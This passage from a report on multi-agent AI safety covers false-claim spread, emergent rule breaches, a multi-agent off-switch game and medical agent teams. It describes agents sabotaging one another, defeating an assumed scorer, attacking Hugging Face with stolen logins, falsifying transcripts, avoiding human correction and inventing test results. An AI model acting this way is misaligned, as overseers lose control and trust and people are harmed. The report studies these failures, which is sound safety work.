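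Making agents more sceptical could stop some false claims from spreading, but it could also make agents more likely to ignore the only one that has the right information. For example, the shop could tell its agents to ignore any claim that only one agent supports. This would block most isolated lies, but it would also block the one agent that knows about the second kettle. More trusting agents would listen to that agent, but also to a liar.

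Mythos 5 did best or nearly best in both tests, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The agents could also consider whether the others had access to the relevant information. If three agents have read the same delivery record and a fourth contradicts them, the fourth is probably wrong. But if only one agent has seen the customer's full order history, the fact that the others don't mention a second kettle isn't evidence that there wasn't one. Recording where each fact came from would make this easier to check.

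Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions. Courts give less weight to witnesses who have something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness from being ignored. Agents usually lack lasting reputations and a shared record of who was right before, so they can't yet rely on such arrangements.

### Blocking an error and undoing its effects

Knowing that a claim is doubtful helps only if the system acts on it. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits every message between agents into individual claims and compares each one with a record of what the system has already confirmed. The program lets matching claims through and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats the rest as uncertain, and either labels them as unconfirmed or checks them against other evidence.

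In the shop, "the customer bought a £65 kettle" would match the order database, but "the £65 kettle is broken" would remain unconfirmed. The shop could let the checker start work on an unconfirmed claim but stop the payer from sending money. If the customer later says the cheaper kettle is the broken one, the shop can use the record to find which decisions relied on the guess and need redoing.

Xie and colleagues tested the program on three frameworks with planted false claims, some of which looked like official policy or urgent security notices. The table shows how often the final output was free of the false claim, averaged over all the tests. The last column shows the average number of tokens per usable result without the false claim.

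| Method | Final output free of the error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,700 |
| Program labels uncertain claims without checking them | 89% | 21,200 |
| Program checks uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,800 |
| Program checks every uncertain claim | 94% | 57,600 |

Checking only the most influential agents, such as orchestrators and those that write summaries, gave almost the same protection as checking every agent, while using about half the tokens. This fits the earlier finding that an orchestrator's errors spread much further than a worker's.

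Some results were weaker than the averages. In one framework, the cheapest version of the program kept false claims that looked like policy out of the final output only 58% of the time. The researchers also built the collection of facts that the program checked claims against, so an organization with incomplete or outdated records would probably get worse results.

Detecting false claims barely helped unless the system also blocked them. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the steps that held back false claims and returned them for correction, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. The system still used many tokens to identify the false claims it let through. This may help explain why warnings did so little good in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

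Correcting an error early also limits how much work has to be redone. In a chain of agents writing software, correcting the error at step two left an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at step six. These figures measure how much work already relied on the error, not how strongly the agents resisted correction.

Saving a job's state before each major step lets a system go back without starting again. Software can restore an earlier version of a draft or file, but the shop can't reliably recover £25 from a customer. The shop should therefore resolve uncertain claims before the payer acts, even if other checks can wait.

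Targeted help can also use fewer tokens than helping every agent. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each system and gave it relevant documents. Compared with giving no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as the targeted approach. It was clearly more accurate than the targeted approach with one of the three models, slightly more accurate with another and slightly less accurate with the third.

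## What goes wrong in groups when each agent seems to work properly?

The checks in the last section look for a false claim that one agent made and others accepted, but some failures involve no such claim. Suppose the shop allows each customer at most £40 in goodwill credit, and lets each of its five service agents issue up to £15 without approval. A customer who complains to three of them can collect £45. Each agent stayed within its own limit, but the total exceeds the shop's limit for one customer. This is an *emergent failure*, which arises from the interaction of agents and can't be found by examining each one alone.

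### Rules that hold for each agent but not for the group

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies such failures in five simulated workplaces, one of which closely resembles this example. Five service agents deal in turn with a customer who tries to take advantage of them. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, a finance agent decides on larger requests, and the customer's total for the quarter must not exceed $40.

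Ma and colleagues count a run as an interaction failure only if a rule was broken and a point where the agents' work met, such as a handoff or a shared budget, helped cause the breach or let it through. They must also cite the steps in the log that prove this. They record separately whether the agents finished the task, because agents can overspend and still leave a customer satisfied.

They ran each workplace with ten models from several companies.

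| Workplace | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Permitted payments together exceed the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Requests for restricted records | Information reaches someone not entitled to it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Contract review | The job goes to a reviewer without the relevant policy documents | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Sales discount | The customer's email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25%) |
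| Incident report | The report wrongly blames a supplier, as a powerful manager had claimed | 24 of 120 (20%) |

In the incident reports, the reviewing agent repeated the false claim that the supplier was to blame in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. Reviewers also opened fewer evidence records when the vice-president made the claim. A smaller follow-up suggested that power mattered more than job title, but with only 12 runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

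The case of the restricted records shows how agents can fail to enforce limits on what a person may see when one agent asks another for information. One agent took a person's question to a specialist agent that had access to the records. The specialist was allowed to read them, and the first agent was allowed to ask, but the person wasn't entitled to everything in the answer. The specialist could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but didn't in any of the 90 runs. The first agent then passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures to the person. In the 30 runs about staff records, the agents never revealed anyone's pay but revealed performance ratings in 21, so they may have been judging by what looked sensitive instead of checking permissions.

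The agents in these tests may not all have worked properly. The service agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often when they were under more pressure to meet performance targets, which a manager might reasonably call careless. But checking wouldn't always be enough when agents work at the same time. If a customer has already received £30, two agents can look at the record at the same moment, each see room for another £10, and bring the total to £50.

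Choosing a better model helps with only some of these failures, and no model was safest in all five workplaces. The two GPT-5.6 models each exceeded the compensation cap in two of six runs, while several other models did so in every run. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed restricted information least often, in one of nine runs, but sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 21 of 24 runs.

Changing the workflow worked more consistently. Ma and colleagues had one agent find the cause of a failure in the logs, a second change the software, and a third review the change. One repair attached the original person's permissions to each request. Another added an independent check of the evidence before a report became official. In 100 new runs, 20 per workplace, the original failure occurred only three times, all in the discount emails.

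These runs used a single model, and a failure that never occurs in 20 runs could still happen up to about 14% of the time. The audits also reported 30 other findings in the repaired workflows, about half of them ordinary operational failures. For the shop, the obvious repair is to keep a single running total for each customer, which the payment software checks and updates in one step before any agent can pay.

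### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A group of agents may also be unwilling to be stopped, even if each agent would be willing on its own. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether an action would help or harm people. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who knows the action's value to approve or stop it. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because the person will allow good actions and block harmful ones.

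Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the person approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects a gain of up to 0.5 waits for approval, and one that expects more acts on its own.

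In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If the other agent is switched off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so each agent waits. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects if the other launches without asking.

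| Agent's choice | First agent expects | Second agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Launching is the best choice for both agents. An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects to lose money. By launching, the agent takes part of that campaign's budget. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice.

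Mutual suspicion can have the same effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose agents defend against cyberattacks. If both agents wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to act, two agents that would defer to people when alone can both act, leaving each country with half the payoff it could have had.

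The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether this one acts or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and show that the argument extends to any number. Refunds to different customers roughly meet this condition, but credits that count towards one customer's cap don't, because two credits that are harmless separately may together exceed the cap.

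The proof depends on strong assumptions. The agents can override the off switch, they choose at the same time without communicating, and each knows what the other believes. They also calculate expected payoffs exactly, which language models may not do. In the advertising example, an agent on its own prefers waiting by only about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with several other ways of combining payoffs, but they don't estimate how often it would occur in practice.

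The result still means that testing each agent alone can't guarantee that a group will accept correction. A shop can avoid depending on the agents' preferences by removing their option to act without approval. If the payment software sends money only after a clerk approves, an agent that would rather not wait can't pay any other way.

### The same choice at the same time

Agents can also get in one another's way by making the same sensible choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work together, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work within the project) "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents had to build something impressive. Although they could discuss their plans, over half chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar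 projects then ran into similar problems.

These agents ran on the same model, with the same or similar instructions and software, so there was little to make them choose differently. This resembles the common-cause failures described earlier, except that nobody has to make a mistake. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

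The effects were more serious when agents competed for a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Each agent had a reason to behave this way. If an agent asks twice as often as the others, it has roughly twice their chance of getting the next place. But if every agent doubles its rate, their chances stay the same and the system has twice as many requests to refuse. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it says success would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. A numbered queue, or a limit on how often each agent can ask, wouldn't need their agreement.

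A group can also leave capacity unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which 16 agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Service B could complete two jobs a round. Service A was down for the first two rounds and could then complete six a round, but the agents' status report was two rounds out of date, so it still showed A as unavailable. Together the services could complete 20 jobs, enough for every agent, but B alone could complete only eight. The groups made too little use of A after it recovered.

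The agents had instructions only to finish their own jobs, and an agent that tried A risked wasting a round. But one agent had to try it before the others could learn from the result. An orchestrator could have sent one agent to test A and told the rest what happened. Agents that make similar choices don't always hurt themselves. For example, sellers that match one another's prices can all profit at their customers' expense.

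### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also gave agents goals that they couldn't all achieve. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies worked on a shared machine for four hours, starting with no information about one another. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times with each model.

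Any of these agents could have worked on the rewrite alone without being disturbed, but in a group, agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down rival programs, disabled other agents' accounts, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

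Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. An agent could win by force, by locking out the others, or because all the others gave up. The agents could also agree to a truce or run out of time without settling the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 did best, reaching a truce in 98% of runs.

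Agents that made peace often removed their harmful code, apologised, and asked for a person to step in. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first locked out the others and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't always better at cooperating and can use force more quickly.

A truce did not guarantee that the users got what they wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best in a contest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then dropped their original instructions. Such an agreement stops the damage, but the agents have made a decision that belonged to the people who gave them the conflicting tasks.

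### How test agents formed a group

The largest known case of agents forming an unplanned group happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

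*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

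ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The group began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store and left them a message there asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

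About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task arrived. The first agent sent its notes to the newcomer because the newcomer had a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became an orchestrator without anyone appointing it. It split the work into projects, gave out hundreds of assignments, and told some agents to recruit others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

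The agents also developed working rules. They named an owner for each shared resource, asked others to hold off while they worked, and let others veto some plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply, and went ahead.

Most of this work was meant to make it look as if an agent had properly solved impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to get the hidden answers, but after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI didn't run one, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had. This false consensus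 was on a much larger scale than the one on AI Village's mailing list.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest of the group information. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly spent their budgets, and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

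### Why did agents join the attack?

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. After an agent reported a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others left their projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period took part. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

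| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

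The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines.

In one case, the group restrained a member. An agent with access to someone's email account planned to ask a researcher for a private dataset, but first asked for consent on the message board. A second agent vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

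In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, but they didn't look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority. A clear way to contact a person might have helped the few agents that considered it, but most never raised the idea.

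### Shared disposition, peer influence or training?

One explanation is that the agents were disposed to act alike before they met. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Different agents also kept finding the same solution. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced its software store and unknowingly erased an earlier message board. Two days later, agents set up two new boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the larger board didn't know about the other.

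This is weaker evidence of a natural tendency than it seems, because agents had also used such boards during training since May, and the model may have learned the habit there.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore an unusual subset of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The figure of more than 90% applies to agents that had already joined a group devoted to cheating, so it is weak evidence of how an average agent would respond to an invitation.

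Peer influence is a second explanation, supported by the remark about "peers doing it". Only 21 of the 100 classified agents gave helping others as a reason, but the board could influence agents without giving them a new motive. It supplied methods, login details and a list of jobs, so an agent that already wanted to beat the scorer could join at once. Agents may also have used their peers' behaviour to justify what they already wanted to do, as Anderson suggests. To separate these effects, researchers could give similar agents the same information without any sign that others were taking part.

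According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training played an important part, and that training agents to help an orchestrator made them more likely to defer to other agents. This fits the behaviour of an agent that agreed to a risky experiment and wrote "We should obey collective." It could also explain why a newcomer with no authority could direct so many others. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, but their investigation did not cover training.

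The three explanations are compatible. A shared disposition best explains why so many agents looked for ways to cheat, and the message board explains how their separate attempts became one large attack. The evidence for the helper training explanation is weaker, because it consists mainly of OpenAI's opinion and a few remarks by agents.

The incident also took place under unusual conditions, in one company's tests on a benchmark that asked agents to break into software and gave many of them impossible tasks. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The incident therefore can't show how often ordinary agents would form such a group.

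Wijk and colleagues estimate that their record covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so the published examples may make the attackers' motives look better than they were.

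Some evidence comes from outside OpenAI. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson considers this case less serious and thinks Anthropic probably also trains agents as helpers. If Anthropic confirmed that, researchers could better judge how readily such training leads to unwanted cooperation.

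## Do teams of AI agents make medical decisions safer?

Hospitals often ask several specialists to discuss a difficult case, and developers have copied this arrangement with AI agents. Studies of whether it helps have had mixed results. Teams have done better when they kept tasks separate or when a strong model reviewed the final advice. They have done worse when one agent passed too little information to the next, or when agents agreed without checking the evidence. Most of these studies used exam questions or past cases, so they don't show what happens to patients when doctors rely on a team of agents.

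### Doing harm by leaving things out

A medical adviser can cause harm by recommending something dangerous, such as a drug the patient can't tolerate, or by leaving out something the patient needs, such as a test that would have revealed a cancer. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of harm in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and changed details to protect the patients' identities. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient.

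The main models in the study made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Even the worst model's advice was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The scoring was strict, often counting an action as missing if a model implied it without stating it. The percentages therefore show the potential harm if a doctor followed the advice to the letter, and don't predict how many patients would be hurt.

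Wu and colleagues also combined leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, a model reviewed its own advice or another model's. In others, one model merged several independent answers. Teams didn't always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. With the same final reviewer and the same number of agents, teams that reviewed other models' work scored 2.6 percentage points higher than those that used self-review. The score covered harmful recommendations and omissions, and a severe error counted as much as three moderate ones.

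How the reviewer combines the agents' answers affects which kind of harm becomes rarer. Suppose three agents each forget a necessary test 20% of the time and each recommend a dangerous drug 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the final plan includes everything that any agent suggests, it omits the test 0.8% of the time but includes the drug 5.9% of the time. If it includes only what at least two agents suggest, it omits the test 10.4% of the time and includes the drug 0.1% of the time. A hospital therefore needs both error rates to judge whether a team is safer.

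Adding agents can reduce these errors, but clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of severe errors.

### Keeping separate tasks apart

A team can also help by giving each agent less to read. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai in New York, tested four models on batches of 5 to 80 small tasks. The models had to find research abstracts, extract information from discharge notes and calculate drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool.

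With five tasks, the workers were right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, accuracy fell to 65.3% for the workers (about 28 wrong answers) and 16.6% for the single agent (about 67). The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed above 91% with workers but fell from 96% to 34% as a single agent. On the largest batches, that model's single agent used 65 times as many tokens as the workers.

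This is good evidence that unrelated tasks interfere with one another when one agent handles them all at once. Each worker did its task alone, so the result isn't evidence that agents improve one another's decisions. A hospital might get the same benefit by giving one agent the 80 tasks one at a time, but Klang and colleagues didn't test that.

The results also provide little evidence about clinical judgment, because the tasks had fixed answers and none involved choosing a diagnosis or treatment. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between a missing dose and a wrong one, although a nurse is more likely to notice a missing dose.

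### How the best parts made a worse team

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) found that a team built from the best model for each job can diagnose patients badly. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel).

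The researchers divided diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. First, each of eight models did all three jobs alone on about half of the cases. The researchers then assigned each job to the model that had scored highest on it and called the resulting team "Best of Breed". They compared this team with 25 other teams and the eight single agents on 1,190 new cases.

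| Result | Best of Breed | Best other team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped gathering information too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Diagnosing agent tried to order tests without permission | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The best single agent was right 75.6% of the time, so it also beat Best of Breed. Only two of the other 25 teams diagnosed less accurately than Best of Breed.

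Part of the problem was how the researchers chose the model that ordered tests. They scored each model by dividing the share of recommended examination types it covered by the number of tests it ordered. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.107, because it covered 64% with about six tests. A model that covered 80% with nine tests would have collected more of the recommended information but scored only 0.089. Across all the systems, this score was almost unrelated to diagnostic accuracy.

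In the Best of Breed team, GPT-4o sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan, particularly for patients with pancreatitis. The diagnosing agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tried to order the missing tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. The best of the other teams correctly diagnosed 174 patients whom Best of Breed got wrong. Best of Breed invented test results for 81 of these patients and gathered too little information for another 63.

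Gemini's high score for diagnosis was also misleading. Gemini had ordered its own tests, so the score didn't measure how well it could diagnose from tests chosen by another model. In the best other team, Gemini ordered the tests and interpreted the results, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis. This team, which swapped the two models' first and last jobs, was right almost ten percentage points more often.

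Bedi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test the whole system before using it. That is sensible, even though the models they tested are now old and newer ones may invent fewer results. An invented scan result can be more dangerous than a missing one, because a doctor who believes it has no reason to order the real scan.

When the researchers compared every team with every single agent, the team diagnosed more accurately 53% of the time. That is close to an even split, so the study doesn't show that teams are generally worse than single agents.

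### Several roles, more computation or a better model?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One doctor lists likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options and one checks the panel's work for consistency. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient, and the system had to ask questions and order tests to learn more.

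| System | Correct diagnosis | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel running on o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels, with a final panel choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Adding the five roles to o3 raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, or about ten cases, and this gain wasn't statistically significant. Running several panels added another 3.6 points. The roles helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

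The panel's clearer benefit with o3 was a 40% cut in costs. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and made the right diagnosis for $795.

Even these gains may not come from having several roles, because the panel had detailed instructions while the single model had a very short prompt. A fairer test would give one agent the same instructions without the roles. Nori and colleagues also didn't report what happens when several ordinary o3 runs are combined, so repeated attempts may explain much of the final 3.6 points. Microsoft has since reported 83% accuracy on complex cases. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), these results still depended heavily on the underlying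 model, and the system brought only limited gains in emergencies.

Other studies more directly compare teams with a single model given extra computation. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) tested a team against a majority vote among seven runs of the same model, GPT-5.2. The team scored 0.511, compared with 0.458 for the vote, while using about 22% as many tokens. Increasing the number of runs from three to seven improved the vote's score by only 0.001. In this test, dividing and revising the work helped more than repeating it, although the team was the paper's own system.

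*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit. In simulated consultations, the best agent system was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Llama 4, the model it ran on, working alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the system used nearly 12 times as many tokens and took twice as long.

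Expanding a panel beyond three specialist agents may add little. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), going from one specialist to three improved precision, the share of proposed diagnoses that were correct, by 8.1%. The added specialists seem to have helped mainly by removing false diagnoses. Adding up to four more brought no clear improvement.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write separate specialist opinions and then combine them into one report. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria used for both, including factual grounding and reasoning. But Bokov and colleagues point out that medical AI teams often get more attempts, more text to work from and a final editor all at once, so a better result doesn't prove that discussion helped.

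These studies suggest that the choice of model usually matters more than the number of roles. Teams seem most useful when the individual models are weaker. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for eye care. Clinical guidelines can also matter more than the team. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, dividing the work among agents reliably helped them spot warning signs only when their instructions included the guidelines.

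### Agreement without a second look

Agreement among AI agents is reassuring only if each agent has examined the case itself. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six medical multi-agent systems 14,400 times on multiple-choice questions, some of which included scans or microscope images. All the agents in a run used the same model. A separate AI auditor looked for ten kinds of failure in how the agents worked together.

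In 98% of the runs where the auditor checked for it, agents repeated their first opinions instead of re-examining the evidence. Repeating a correct opinion is harmless but doesn't provide a second opinion. In 17% of runs, an agent reported a finding that the case didn't support. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's title, such as "radiologist", rather than on that agent's evidence.

The system also rejected a correct minority view in 5% of runs. In one case, a radiology agent identified enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but two other agents classified them as normal, and the system followed the majority. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread. The agent that combined their work treated the conflict as a difference in wording.

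Correct minority views lost more often in later rounds. The rate was about 4% when the system first combined the agents' opinions and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Easy cases often end early and leave the harder ones for later rounds, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more discussion made the agents worse.

The auditor's percentages are approximate, because medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 failures it reported. The final answers are separate evidence that teams aren't always better, since many teams scored lower than a single strong model.

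### What a doctor sees when agents disagree

The systems that Zhu and colleagues tested produce one answer, either by a vote or through an agent that makes the final decision. A doctor who sees only that answer can't tell whether the agents agreed. For the brain scan, the screen might show "ventricles normal". It would be more useful to show "two agents report normal ventricles, the radiology agent reports enlargement, and nobody has rechecked the image". The doctor would then know which part of the scan to examine.

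Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors how the agents voted, why any of them disagreed, what evidence they used and which contradictions remain. They also say doctors should trust an answer less if it changes between rounds without new information, or if agents support it for incompatible reasons. They didn't test whether seeing this information helps doctors make better decisions.

Disagreement among agents is a useful warning, but agents can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three medical agents had the same error rates as the shop's three policy checkers, which shared 30% of their errors and gave a wrong majority 4.4% of the time. The agents would disagree on about 19% of cases. A doctor who reviewed only those cases would save a lot of time but could catch only about a third of the majority's errors, because all three agents would agree on the rest.

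*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes adding an agent whose role is to challenge the others, with objections that vary in force depending on how much the group agrees. This might prompt the other agents to re-examine the case, but the doctor should know that the system assigned one agent to object. Otherwise, the doctor could mistake routine objections in an ordinary case for a real dispute.

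Doctors may also have little time to read a debate. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians planned treatment with and without an AI assistant. AI access improved their plans, but they often left out the assistant's good recommendations. When they used it, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The assistant was a single model, but a panel that produces several pages of discussion would probably have the same problem. The panel's display should therefore show the disputed finding first, with a link to the scan or test result.

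More explanation from AI agents won't necessarily make a doctor's decisions safer. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A dissenting agent could mislead a doctor in the same way, so the doctor needs the original evidence as well as the agent's reasons.

### From recorded cases to real patients

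Most tests of medical agent teams still use written questions or old records. For example, *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) describes EvoMDT, a five-agent system. Researchers gave it the records of 405 cancer patients and compared its advice with treatment plans that experts had already written. This comparison can show whether the agents agree with specialists, but not whether patients would have lived longer or had fewer side effects.

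Recorded cases also reveal missed diagnoses more easily than harmful actions. Every patient in Bedi's study had one of four diseases, and none of Microsoft's *New England Journal of Medicine* cases involved a healthy person, so neither study could measure how often a team would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, a mistake that might lead to unnecessary surgery or drugs. When MAI-DxO ordered a test that the original case didn't mention, the simulation supplied a plausible result. A real patient might have suffered a complication from the test or waited days for the result.

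Some multi-agent systems are already used in patient care. Bokov and colleagues list CLARITY as a deployed system that helps with consultations, directs patients to the right service and assesses how urgently they need care. Deployment alone doesn't show whether it makes those decisions safer.

Microsoft's latest results also come from simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they didn't establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. To show whether the system is safer, researchers would need to count unnecessary tests and treatments as well as missed diagnoses, and follow what happened to the patients.

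## What happens when many trading or pricing agents share a market?

Agents that trade shares or set prices mostly work for competing firms, and each firm can test only its own agents. The agents in a medical team, by contrast, all work for one hospital, which can change their roles or stop them all. The earlier finding that teams of agents do well at financial analysis is weak evidence about markets, because the agents in those teams shared a goal.

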